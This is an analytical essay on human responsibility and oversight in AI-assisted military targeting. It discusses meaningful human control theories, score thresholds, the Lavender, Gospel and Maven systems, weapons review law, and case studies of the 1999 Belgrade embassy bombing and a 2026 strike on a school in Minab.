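Diplomats and campaigners had called for "meaningful human control" over weapons for several years without agreeing on what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) offered a theory of it in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They argue that having a human present is not enough, since that person may only be pressing a button by reflex when a light comes on. They start from the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza, who hold a person responsible for an action when it comes from a decision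 process that is the person's own and responds to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count the software as part of that process and derive two conditions for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing.

Tracking requires the people and software together to respond to the relevant facts and moral reasons. A correct answer isn't enough, because the answer must also change when the facts do. For a targeting system, this means roughly:

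- if the building were a military target, the system would identify it as one;
- if it were not, the system would not.

Their example is an image classifier that separated wolves from huskies very well, but researchers found that it was detecting snow in the background. The bakery software made the same kind of mistake. It responded to vans and crates, so it would have marked the building whether it held drones or bread. The major's image check should have corrected this. If she had opened the image, the process as a whole would have responded to the facts even though the software didn't.

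Tracing requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Suppose the engineers know that the software often mislabels buildings but think the officers are responsible for strikes, while the colonel accepts that responsibility but thinks the software is nearly always right. Nobody has both kinds of understanding, so there is a responsibility gap. Better training and an error report for the colonel might close it, which makes the theory more hopeful than Matthias's.

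Responsibility can also trace back to an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be incapable of driving safely when he crashes, but he is to blame because he chose to drink. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply this idea to pilots, who, before relying on a collision-avoidance system, should find out whether it will let them do their duty. Likewise, a colonel who takes over a targeting cell should find out whether its pace leaves time for checks. Designers must make it possible to find these things out.

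The theory leaves a lot to judgment, including how reliably a system must respond to the facts. A more serious limit for approvals is that one suitable person anywhere in the chain satisfies tracing. A well-informed general could satisfy it while the colonel who approves each strike understands almost nothing. Meaningful control over the whole system therefore doesn't show that a particular approval is real.

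### Blaming the nearest person

An approver who understands almost nothing may still get the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the title term for people who are blamed for a failure despite having had little control over the system, comparing them to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

Her main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open, and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the core melted. Managers had ignored earlier trouble with the filters where the accident began. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed "human error" in a front-page headline. A presidential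 commission found systemic problems, but it too stressed that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures".

Elish argues that the focus on the operators hid the choices of designers, managers and regulators, though she doesn't claim that the operators did nothing wrong. We can't tell from two well-known accidents how often this happens, and neither involved a military strike, but the pattern fits an approver who sees only what the software displays. It fits the colonel less well, because he had the authority to ask for the image and no urgent reason to hurry. Blaming him is fair as long as the inquiry also examines other people's choices.

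### Can commanders or units take the responsibility?

Some philosophers and military researchers think the chain of command solves the problem. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss Roorda's argument that commanders remain responsible if they follow NATO's targeting procedures when deploying an autonomous weapon, and are clearly at fault if they use it outside the conditions it can handle. One objection is that a procedure can require a commander to understand a weapon without giving them that understanding. Before each deployment, a general would have to judge the system's accuracy, its ability to comply with the law in that setting, its resistance to tampering and the operators' training, among other things.

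In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose a "blank check", in which someone of sufficiently high standing accepts responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do. This would give investigators and families a person to question, and might make that person more careful about what to deploy. But agreeing to take responsibility doesn't make someone blameworthy. A general who volunteers to answer for a strike that no reasonable care could have prevented is accountable for it but not at fault.

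Responsibility can also be shared. Schulzke's *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* answers Sparrow by locating responsibility in the military hierarchy as a whole. This fits the bakery case, where all three officers fell short. Sharing works only if each person's part is clear. Otherwise the major can assume that the colonel will catch any mistakes, while the colonel assumes that the major has already caught them.

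The newest proposal replaces control with command. Devitt introduced the term in *Meaningful human command* (2023), proposing instructions written in advance, like a patient's directive about future medical care. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, base their version on mission command, in which commanders give subordinates a goal and limits and let them decide how to proceed. They argue that constant supervision gives up the speed of autonomous systems and depends on radio links that an enemy can jam. They would secure accountability through the unit's controls and norms, and say that "a chain of responsibility is always present" because people decide to deploy the machine.

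In one fictional example, a robot vehicle carries a wounded soldier to surgery. The commander chooses one of three routes and tells the vehicle to report any deviation that adds more than 5 percent to the journey. A fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7 percent, the radio fails, and the vehicle takes the detour. The commander approves it when it is already under way.

This seems sensible for an evacuation, since waiting could kill the soldier. But the commander's approval of the detour made no difference, and in a strike, approval could come after people had been killed. The broader claim also fails to separate authority from responsibility. A chain of command shows who was entitled to decide, but as the case of the engineers and the colonel shows, every post can be filled without anyone meeting the conditions for blame. Meaningful human command is more convincing if the commander sets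 narrow limits and knows how the machine behaves within them, and the approval that matters is then the earlier one, given when the limits were set.

### Four tests of a real approval

The legal and moral conditions together suggest four tests for an approval. Failing one doesn't automatically excuse the approver. The colonel is responsible for the failure if he chose not to look, but much of the blame moves to his superiors if they left him no time to do so.

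1. The approver had relevant information independent of the recommendation. This follows from the knowledge condition and from the legal duty to do everything feasible to verify a target. A second summary of the machine's output doesn't count, but a recent image does, as long as the approver can interpret it. What else counts is disputed. Matthias's argument implies that independent checking is sometimes impossible, while tracing emphasizes understanding the system more than examining each target. A known error rate helps an approver decide how hard to check, but it can't reveal that this building is a bakery.

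2. The approver had time to weigh the information. Without it, neither knowledge nor control can affect the decision. This is the least disputed test. Hepworth and colleagues question whether a person must approve each action as it happens, which is different from saying that an approver can do the job without time. How much time is enough depends on the target and on how many others are waiting.

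3. The approver could refuse without penalty. This is the most disputed test. Matthias makes a choice among alternatives part of responsibility, but Fischer and Ravizza do not. On their view, an officer who studies the evidence and approves out of conviction is responsible even if her commander would have overruled a refusal. The law also rarely accepts an order as an excuse. A penalty may therefore reduce blame without removing it, but it still makes the approval a poor safeguard, because an officer who fears for her career may pass a target she doubts.

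An experiment by Faas and colleagues suggests that a formal right to refuse is not enough to make an approver responsible. They had 274 people handle ten emergencies on a simulated drone, with an AI system allowing them one, two, four or six actions. Everyone could also reject all the actions, but people did so in fewer than 2 percent of decisions, probably because rejection couldn't save the drone. After a final crash that nobody could prevent, those allowed a single action felt less responsible than the others. The study measured how responsible people felt, not whether they deserved blame. An officer deciding on a strike also has a better alternative than the participants did, because refusing leaves the building standing.

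4. Investigators can identify the approver afterwards. This is a condition of accountability rather than blame, because a person can be guilty without anyone finding out. Hepworth and colleagues would place accountability with the unit, whereas Sparrow wants individuals to answer for deaths. A unit can explain its procedures and change them, but only a person can say why they approved this strike. A name alone isn't enough for that. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) gives the example of logs that record what an operator could see when approving, as well as the decision. Such a log would show whether the bakery image was on the colonel's screen, one click away, or not available to him at all.

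## Approving the AI system and its settings

Before any target appears, people choose which software to field, what data it reads, how old the data may be, what counts as a target, and what score triggers a nomination. These choices would not appear in a log of what the colonel saw on his screen, so no one could tell from that log how the bakery got there. Together, the choices make up the first approval point. They can largely determine how many wrong targets reach the officers who approve strikes, and how long those officers have to review each one.

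### What a threshold does

Targeting software often produces a score, and someone has to set the threshold at which it flags a target. A lower threshold catches more real targets but also wrongly flags more people and objects (false positives).

In a hypothetical example, software scores 1,000,000 people, of whom 30,000 belong to an armed group. A loose setting detects 80 percent of the members and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. A strict setting detects 50 percent of the members and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else.

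| | Loose setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Members flagged | 24,000 | 15,000 |
| Members missed | 6,000 | 15,000 |
| Other people flagged | 9,700 | 970 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 29 percent | 6 percent |

At the loose setting, 29 percent of the flags are wrong despite an error rate of 1 percent, because the software can wrongly flag any of 970,000 non-members and there are only 30,000 members to find.

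The error rate is even higher among the people whom only the loose setting flags. Moving from the strict setting to the loose one adds 9,000 members and 8,730 non-members, so nearly half of the extra flags are wrong. A commander who lowers the threshold to get more targets should expect the new ones to be much less reliable than the average.

The threshold also determines the reviewers' workload. If a proper check takes an hour, 100 analysts working 12-hour days would need four weeks to get through the loose list and less than two weeks for the strict one. Anyone who loosens the setting without adding analysts or time also shortens every later check.

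Sylvia (2025) argues that a high threshold reduces deaths from misidentification if the system is otherwise good, while a low one could make a campaign effectively indiscriminate. The harm a low threshold does depends on what happens to the flags afterwards. Armies also have reason to avoid very strict settings, since the one in the example misses 15,000 fighters who may go on to kill people. A commander should decide how many civilians to put at risk to find more fighters, and the decision shouldn't fall to an engineer by default.

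### Which data, and how old

Deciding whom to score matters as much as the threshold. If the software in the example scored two million people and the armed group still had 30,000 members, the loose setting would wrongly flag 19,700 people, or 45 percent of the list.

The right age limit for data depends on the kind of fact. A building may keep the same use for decades, although relying on old data can still be disastrous, as at Minab. A phone can change hands in an afternoon, and if 2 percent of phones did so each week (again an illustrative figure), 18 percent would have a different user after ten weeks. A system could be set not to nominate anyone whose phone or address analysts had not confirmed within a fixed period. The major's standing order to check imagery less than 30 days old applies the same rule manually. Like a strict threshold, a strict age limit excludes some real targets.

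Error rates can also change when nobody adjusts the settings. An Israeli reservist interviewed for the London Review of Books recalled that in the first weeks of the Gaza war in 2023, the phone network had failed and people with ties to Hamas's fighters had got rid of their handsets. Suppose something like this halved the detection rate at the loose setting, while the software still flagged 1 percent of everyone else. It would flag 12,000 members and 9,700 others, and a test from before the war would not show the change.

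### Lavender and Gospel

In *Lavender*, Abraham (2024) gives the most detailed account of a real threshold, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who served in the Gaza war. The officers said that the system, also called Lavender, rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. Engineers had trained it on known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and it looked for the same characteristics in surveillance data on most of the territory's 2.3 million people. Nadibaidze and colleagues describe a similar earlier US program, Skynet, which scored people in Pakistan from their phone records to find couriers for terrorist groups.

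According to Washington Post sources cited by The Jerusalem Post, a person's score could rise if they were in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, appeared in Hamas files, or often changed their address and phone number. The last is a poor indicator in a war that displaces huge numbers of people.

Before the war, the army reserved strikes on people in their homes for senior militants, and officers had to cross-check the evidence on each one. After the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023, it allowed such strikes on any member of the group's military wing, regardless of rank. Analysts could not research tens of thousands of people individually. About two weeks into the war, Abraham's sources said, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected and found it right about 90 percent of the time. The army then let officers adopt its lists without examining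 the raw intelligence. For junior suspects, officers only had to check that the target was a man, since the armed groups have no women in their ranks. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target.

Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people at its peak. If 10 percent were errors, it wrongly marked 3,700 people, though not all of them were necessarily attacked. The real number of errors could easily have been higher, because the sample's error rate applies only to the setting in use when staff took the sample. A senior officer, whom Abraham calls B., said that on days without enough targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold". As in the illustrative example, the people added by lowering the threshold were probably wrong choices more often than average.

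The definition of a correct answer was also loose. According to Abraham, the sample tested whether people were affiliated with Hamas, which also ran Gaza's government. B. said that when the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the machine's results included police officers and civil defense workers. Another source said that the training data included employees of the Internal Security Ministry. A test of affiliation might count a police officer as a correct result, even though he would normally be a civilian under the law of armed conflict unless he belonged to an armed group or took part in the fighting. The Lieber Institute, which studies the law of war at West Point, warns that broad or ambiguous categories produce systematically flawed results.

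Checking that the target was a man would have caught few of these mistakes, since many of the people in the sources' other examples would have been men. Those examples were militants' relatives, people who shared a name and nickname with an operative, and people using an operative's old phone.

Some of the officers defended the system. One thought a junior militant wasn't worth an analyst's time, and B. trusted a statistical method more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. B. has a point, since grieving analysts also make mistakes and their error rate is unknown. But this is a reason to give analysts the score as a second opinion, not to stop them examining the evidence. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* also finds no sign of a process for correcting Lavender while it was in use.

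Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, suggests buildings and other structures as targets. Sources cited by Nadibaidze and colleagues said that their superiors judged them by how many targets they produced, and that staff reviewing targets before an attack didn't need to spend long on them. According to official figures, 15,000 targets were struck in the first 35 days, or about 430 a day. None of these accounts gives an error rate for Gospel. In a statement quoted in NE Herald's *Lavender and Gospel*, the army described its goal as a "complete match" between the machine's recommendation and a person's identification. A high match rate could mean that the software is accurate or that people are copying its recommendations.

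#### The army's denials

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejects most of this. In a statement last updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) says it is "completely false" that either system autonomously selects targets. It describes Lavender as a database that organizes existing intelligence, and says being listed there is never enough to make someone a target. According to the IDF, an analyst must examine the evidence independently, an authorized intelligence officer must approve the target, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. The NZ Herald reports that the army has also said the tools have made targeting more accurate and reduced harm to civilians.

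In a reply to the Guardian, the IDF denied using any AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". That denial is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture by the head of the army's data science and AI center. In footage that Abraham obtained, the center's head described a system that finds dangerous people by their resemblance to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said, though he stressed that people make the final decisions.

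The rest of the army's denial conflicts less with the officers' account than it seems to, because the army mostly describes what its rules require, while the officers describe what their units did in the first weeks of the war. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds the two accounts partly compatible and asks whether any real vetting followed the machine's initial screening.

Outsiders can't settle this because the army has not opened its systems to them and the officers are anonymous. Fortune (2024) could not verify the officers' claims. But the reservist in the London Review of Books, who served in a unit that supplied target lists, also said that commanders "wanted to show success, so they lowered their standards". Human Rights Watch (2024) separately concluded that four digital tools the army used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

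#### Who chose the settings?

If Abraham's sources are right, several groups of people shaped Lavender's output:

| Choice | Who made it, according to the sources |
|---|---|
| Using the lists without further research | The army, after the sample check |
| Which people count as targets | The army, which extended the category to all ranks |
| Whose records to train on | The data science team, at least in part |
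| How old the data may be | Not described |
| The threshold | Unnamed officers, under pressure to find more targets |

None of these entries contains a name. B. complained of superiors shouting "Bring us more targets", but did not say who ordered each change in the threshold or whether anyone recorded it. In its statement, the IDF specifies who must approve a target but not who may change a setting. An investigator could perhaps find the officer who spent 20 seconds on a particular man, but still not learn who set the threshold that marked the man as a target.

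### How accurate is Maven?

Bloomberg reported in February 2024 that soldiers in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified tanks 84 percent of the time, while Maven was right about 60 percent of the time, and less than 30 percent in snow. That month, according to Nadibaidze and colleagues, US forces used Maven to help find targets for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria, and people double-checked its suggestions.

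By May 2024 the director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which helps run Maven, was claiming that its models "meet or exceed" human performance at detecting, classifying and tracking objects. Nadibaidze and colleagues quote no figures in support. Both claims are now old, and image recognition has improved a great deal since. Officials' more recent claims about Maven, including those in Stanley's testimony to Congress, have mostly been about speed and volume.

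Even an up-to-date percentage would mean little without the threshold used to produce it. Software that labeled every vehicle a tank would find 100 percent of tanks, but it would also mislabel every other vehicle. An officer relying on Maven needs to know how often it misses real targets and how often it flags things that aren't targets, at the current setting and in similar terrain and weather.

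### Does weapons review cover the software?

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to determine, when they study, develop, acquire or adopt a "new weapon, means or method of warfare", whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. If this review covers software that only advises, it would be a natural place to examine settings before a war.

Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, argues that it often does. He defines a means of warfare as equipment that isn't a weapon but directly affects a force's offensive capability. This definition excludes navigation software but covers Lavender and Gospel because they help people identify enemy forces and buildings, even if humans make the final decision. Lavender qualifies even if it is called a database, since the IDF says the database helps analysts identify members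 of armed groups.

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) consider the question less settled because states have not addressed it systematically. They report that the ICRC favors reviewing both decision-support software built into weapon platforms and software that influences how forces use weapons.

Israel and the United States, the two countries whose systems are best known, have not joined the Protocol. Both review new weapons, but the United States does so as a matter of policy and denies that Article 36 is customary law. According to Buchan, the United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems, so Maven's status depends on whether it is part of a weapon system. He would treat all of Iron Dome, Israel's missile defense system, as one weapon system because an unbroken chain runs from identifying a rocket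 to firing at it. A version of Maven in which one tap connects the sensor to the weapon comes close to that. But a US Army definition covers only components with a direct injuring or damaging effect, which seems to exclude software that ranks targets. The US directive on autonomy in weapons is also about weapon systems.

#### When a setting changes

A review before fielding may not cover the threshold officers use a year later. Buchan thinks a material change calls for a new review, but rejects continuous review of AI systems. Turning a defensive cyber tool into one that attacks enemy networks would be a material change, but making a drone lighter to save fuel would not.

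Lowering a threshold should count as a material change if it greatly affects whom the software flags. In the illustrative example, it multiplies the number of wrongly flagged people by ten without any change to the code. But lawyers can't conduct a full review every time a unit runs short of targets. It would be more practical for the review to set a range of approved thresholds, a maximum age for the data and a minimum human check, and for anyone who wants to go beyond these limits to seek a new review. This fits Buchan's view that reviews should set out how commanders can use a system lawfully.

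Legal review would still be an imperfect safeguard. Fewer than 20 countries are known to conduct weapons reviews, and they usually keep the results secret. Reviewing lawyers also depend on technical experts, who can't always explain why a model behaves as it does. Buchan warns that without such an explanation, a model's good record of telling fighters from civilians may be "more luck than judgement".

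### Is the person who sets the threshold more responsible?

Sir David Omand, a former head of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, told The National (2024) that if things were going wrong in Gaza, it was because people had "the wrong rules", not because machines were malfunctioning. On this view, whoever set the rules might seem more responsible than an officer who approved one strike.

The scale of the choice supports this. In the example, moving from the strict setting to the loose one puts 8,730 more non-members on the list, while the approver of a single strike makes at most one of those mistakes. If the person setting the threshold has seen the error rates, they can also foresee with near certainty that thousands of people will be wrongly flagged, though not which people.

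A prosecutor would probably fail to show that setting a threshold with a predictable error rate meets the International Criminal Court's demanding standard of virtual certainty. Setting a threshold isn't directing an attack, and any general who orders a thousand strikes can be virtually certain that some will hit the wrong target. The law doesn't treat every such general as a war criminal, so a prosecutor would need more than a predictable error rate.

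The main reply is that the choice is too remote from any particular death. Blanchard and Bruun point out that a false identification by decision-support software causes harm only if a person acts on it. A health official who sets the cutoff for a cancer screening test knows that some healthy people will test positive, but we don't hold the official responsible for needless operations, because doctors are supposed to do a biopsy before operating.

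This reply works only if the later check actually catches errors. In the example, 485 of the 9,700 wrong flags get through if reviewers catch 95 percent of them, and 8,730 get through if they catch 10 percent. An officer who lowers the threshold knowing that reviewers have 20 seconds per person can't claim their review as the safeguard. By Abraham's account, dropping the requirement to examine the evidence brought every later change in the threshold much closer to a decision to kill.

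An approver can be more to blame for a death than the person who set the threshold, because the approver may have information about the individual that nobody could have had when choosing the setting. If an officer sees a recent report that a flagged man drives an ambulance and approves the strike anyway, he is more to blame for that death than whoever chose the threshold. The setter is still responsible for running a process with a predictable number of mistakes, while the officer is responsible for failing to stop this one. Blaming one doesn't excuse the other, even in part, and superiors who demand more targets without providing time to check them share the blame.

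An Israeli intelligence veteran told the London Review of Books that sitting in an office setting the parameters for how many civilians an algorithm may allow a strike to kill was "the ultimate abdication of responsibility". Although the task can feel remote, the person who sets the parameters may be deciding more than anyone else in the chain. That person can answer for a threshold only if they know its false-positive and false-negative rates and how much time reviewers will have for each flag. The record of any change to the threshold should include these figures and the approver's name.

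## Building and checking the target list

Every planned target has a folder, whether software flagged it recently or an analyst entered it in a database years ago. Staff build the folder, check it and add the target to a list from which commanders choose. This is the second approval point, and most of the information about a target enters the chain here. The officer who later approves the strike can ask for more but usually starts from the folder.

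### What each check covers

Analysts begin target development with a database record, then add images and reports. Just Security notes that US doctrine requires current target data and a review of intelligence from all sources, so copying an old code from the database isn't enough.

Vetting then checks whether the target folder is accurate, and validation checks whether the force may attack the target, assuming the folder is accurate. If the folder wrongly describes a school as a naval building, a lawyer at the validation stage can reason correctly from it and still clear an attack on the school. Legal review would therefore not have exposed the error behind the Minab strike, according to Just Security.

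| Check | What the reviewers receive | Who signs or advises | Optional? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target development | The database record, images and reports | Analysts on the targeting staff | No |
| Vetting | The folder, plus whatever the agencies hold themselves | Intelligence agencies, whose opinion doesn't bind the commander | Yes |
| Validation | The folder, the commander's guidance, the rules of engagement and legal advice | A board or other delegate of the commander | No |
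| Approval of the priority list | A briefing and one entry per target | The joint force commander or a delegate | No |
| Review 24 to 48 hours before the strike | The folder, and a comparison of old and new images if someone asks for it | Reviewers on the staff | Only the image comparison |

After the target folder is complete, the two optional checks are the most likely to add evidence from outside it. Leaving them optional saves time, which is reasonable for a tank factory that analysts photographed last month. But the legal duty to do everything feasible to verify a target still applies when a commander skips vetting, so someone has to verify the target another way.

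### When reviews share a source

Suppose 1,000 wrong entries reach two reviewers, each of whom misses 20 percent of errors. If they work from separate evidence, the first lets 200 errors through and the second lets through 40 of those, or 4 percent of the total. This calculation holds only if the second reviewer is no more likely to miss the errors the first one missed than any others. If both reviewers instead check each target against the same database record, and the records are wrong, both will find that the targets match and they can miss all 1,000 errors.

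Real reviews usually fall somewhere in between, because a careful reader can spot some errors from the record alone, such as coordinates in the sea. Let *c* be the share of errors that nobody could spot from the record, and suppose that each reviewer independently misses 20 percent of the rest. After *n* reviews, the share of errors still in the list is *c* + (1 − *c*) × 0.2ⁿ. If *c* is 10 percent, the results are:

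| Checks | Errors left out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| One review of the record | 280 |
| Two reviews of the record | 136 |
| Five reviews of the record | 100 |
| Two reviews of the record and one of a recent image | 27 |

The last row assumes that the person studying the image also misses 20 percent of all the errors, both those visible in the record and those it hides. Increasing the number of record reviews from two to five removes 36 errors, while one check of different evidence removes 109.

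Extra signatures can even do harm. A colonel who sees that four offices have cleared a target will feel surer of it and may check it less carefully, although all four read the same record. Vetting can also lack an independent source. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) oversees the main target database, so if its analysts vet a target by consulting that database, they are relying on the same agency record they are supposed to check.

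### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade

On May 7, 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, a US bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade with satellite-guided bombs and killed three Chinese journalists. The intended target was the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms procurement agency about 300 meters away.

Just Security mentions reports that the United States relied on an outdated map. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, described a longer series of mistakes to Congress that July. CIA staff knew the procurement agency's street address but not its exact position, so they estimated it from addresses on nearby streets. They used a method meant for navigating on the ground and identified the wrong building.

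Military reviewers then checked the databases, which should have shown that the building was an embassy. China had moved the embassy in 1996, but the databases still listed it in another part of the city. Reviewers also confirmed that the coordinates matched the target's record, but that record was itself a product of the original mistake. Nobody consulted anyone who knew the building. One intelligence officer suspected that the procurement agency was somewhere else and telephoned colleagues about it, but his doubts didn't stop the strike.

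China never accepted that the bombing was an accident. If Tenet's account is right, though, the bombing was an almost pure case of common-source error. Several offices reviewed the target, but none had evidence that could have contradicted the record.

### The school in Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab shared a block with buildings of the naval branch of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, and the school building once belonged to the base. Just Security, drawing on New York Times reporting and satellite images, dates the separation to between 2013 and 2016. In those years a fence was built, watchtowers were removed and three public entrances were opened. A sports field was added on the asphalt, and the walls were painted blue and pink. The school also had a website or other online presence for years.

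The DIA's entry for the site didn't change. In 2019 an analyst noticed what had happened and wrote a note, according to a Los Angeles Times report that The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarizes. But the digital tool the analyst used had no link to the official target database, and the note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database. Like the Belgrade officer, the analyst had the right information but no effective way to get it into the record that everyone else would read.

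That database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on people entering changes by hand. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. At least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the official one. The Pentagon had ample warning that its target records were going out of date. In the mid-2010s, some of the target data for Syria was 10 or 20 years old, and in 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, reported long-standing deficiencies.

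The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the imagery staff used for Minab was seven years old, so it would date from about 2019. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter's account of a Bloomberg investigation, reports that a 2018 satellite image already showed painted walls, a soccer pitch and playground markings. If both reports are right, old imagery can't be the whole explanation, because even the old picture should have shown a school to anyone who studied it closely. The Belgrade reviewers had a harder task, since their satellite images gave no sign that the building was an embassy.

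#### The warnings

Commanders never received the analyst's note, but they did have a more general warning. Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (CNN, July 2026) reported that databases contained warnings of severely outdated intelligence on possible targets in Iran. Senior commanders bypassed the warnings and approved strikes, including the one that hit the school. Two of Cohen's sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war, and that it contributed directly to the mistake.

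The commanders apparently didn't know that the building was a school, but if Cohen's sources are right, they knew their records were old, which affects how much they are to blame. Because the site was fixed and recent images were easy to get, that knowledge would have given them good reason to order a new look at the site before approving the target.

Cohen doesn't report how many targets carried warnings. If most did, commanders may have stopped noticing them, or may have had to choose between delaying much of the opening attack and accepting the risk. That choice would have been hard in wartime, but somebody should still be able to explain it.

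The Decoder reports that Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether that review included the optional vetting by intelligence agencies. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable to skip vetting for strikes on the first day of a campaign. Even if the agencies vetted the school, they may have relied on the same entry.

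#### The missing civilian-protection staff

In 2022 the Pentagon launched a strategy called Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response, under which one group of reviewers would have started from the civilians in the area instead of the target record. The strategy called for mapping where civilians were in real time and analyzing the risks to them in depth before an attack. The Trump administration ended the program in 2025, as Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made "lethality" a priority, according to Allam's *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (March 10, 2026).

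*Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) reported on July 20 that Central Command's civilian-harm team had shrunk from ten people to one. Erfan writes that the cuts removed roughly 90 percent of such staff across the department, leaving fewer than 20. No civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

Current and former officials told Allam that the program would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians harmed over the previous year. It is harder to say whether it would have saved this school. Ten people could not have studied a thousand targets in depth in the last days of February, but they could have mapped schools near Iranian bases long before then, without relying on the DIA's entry.

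The shortage of people to check targets began before these cuts. Jack Shanahan, the retired Air Force general who led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism. By 2017 he could barely find people to fill the jobs. He still saw no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence.

#### The strike and the death toll

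Missiles hit the school between about 10:00 and 10:45 a.m. on February 28, 2026. Just Security reports that between 170 and 264 pupils were there, most of them girls aged 7 to 12, and describes three impacts in rapid succession. After the first, the principal reportedly moved pupils into a prayer room and called their parents to collect them. The second missile hit the prayer room, and the third probably landed close by. Erfan counts two missiles and writes that only a few of the children in the prayer room survived. Nobody has publicly established whether anyone reassessed the target between the impacts.

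In September a UN fact-finding mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, according to AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The mission ruled out a stray missile and accidental damage from an attack on the neighboring compound. The missiles therefore seem to have gone where staff aimed them, which places the mistake in the target list.

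Estimates of the death toll range from a little over 150 to 182. The highest is from Cohen, who cites Iranian state media for a count of 168 children and 14 adults. AP, also citing state media, gives 168 as the total. In a March statement, the UN human rights chief also referred to a reported 168 deaths among pupils, staff and others (OHCHR, 2026). The figure of 182 may therefore come from mistaking the total for the number of children. Just Security put the toll at 165 or more, and New Lines Institute's *The Legal Implications of Targeting a Girls' Elementary School in Iran* put it at 175 or more.

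Later counts are lower. Amnesty International USA's *Four Months After Horrific Minab School Airstrike, Accountability Delayed* (2026) reports more than 150 deaths, including 120 children. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that Minab's prosecutor counted 156 dead, among them 120 pupils, 26 teachers and seven parents, and that the UN mission counted 157, including 123 children. A toll of about 156 seems most likely because these two counts are the most detailed and nearly agree, although they may rest on some of the same local records.

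### Was AI one of the causes?

Early accounts mostly blamed people and their records. On March 11, 2026, the New York Times reported the preliminary military finding that the United States was responsible. Human Rights Watch (2026) called for reform the next day, citing the reported use of outdated targeting data. On March 26, Just Security wrote that investigators were also looking at an AI-assisted mapping tool, but that officials thought it was an unlikely cause. The headline of Albergotti's report on pre-strike reviews went further and said AI was not to blame. In July, Cohen's sources blamed senior commanders, and a US official told him that the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps.

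The UN mission published its report on September 17. *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* (Rona, 2026) says the mission attributed the strike to a reckless failure of target verification but could have made a more convincing case. The US government rejected the findings.

Bloomberg's investigation, also from September 2026, added overreliance on AI to the list of causes. According to Erfan's September 20 account, it cited officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased internal review, who also named flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and staff cuts. Maven let staff build and vet target lists in minutes instead of hours. Some people at Central Command reportedly expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence about the site, but it didn't.

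Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. This is fair as a statement about who maintains the DIA's database. But some staff thought the software was checking the intelligence, while Palantir thought that was someone else's job. Under the doctrine, the intelligence agencies don't share the commander's risk either. This leaves an alarming gap, because everyone could assume that someone else was doing the check.

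Erfan's headline that the Pentagon blames AI goes too far, because the Pentagon has published no such finding and the officials listed AI as one cause among several. "Overreliance on AI" also contradicts the earlier accounts less than it seems to, since people decided how far to rely on Maven and how little time to leave for other checks. The retired general David Petraeus said on October 23 that he believed a human made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). He may well be right, but a human can make the final decision and still rely too much on software.

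Reports conflict over what Maven did. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. Albergotti wrote that the military was using AI less for fixed sites that were already on a list. The Minab compound was such a site. If Maven recommended it, the system made a strike based on an old mistake more likely. If Maven only displayed an entry that staff had already chosen, it failed to warn them. Maven's logs could probably settle this, but the inquiry remains unpublished.

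### Would an AI cross-check have caught the error?

Anyone with commercial satellite images or open mapping data could have found out that the building was a school. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that software could compare targets with services such as Google Maps and send anomalies to a person. Such software would add evidence from outside the target record, like the recent image in the earlier example, and could recheck the whole list every week.

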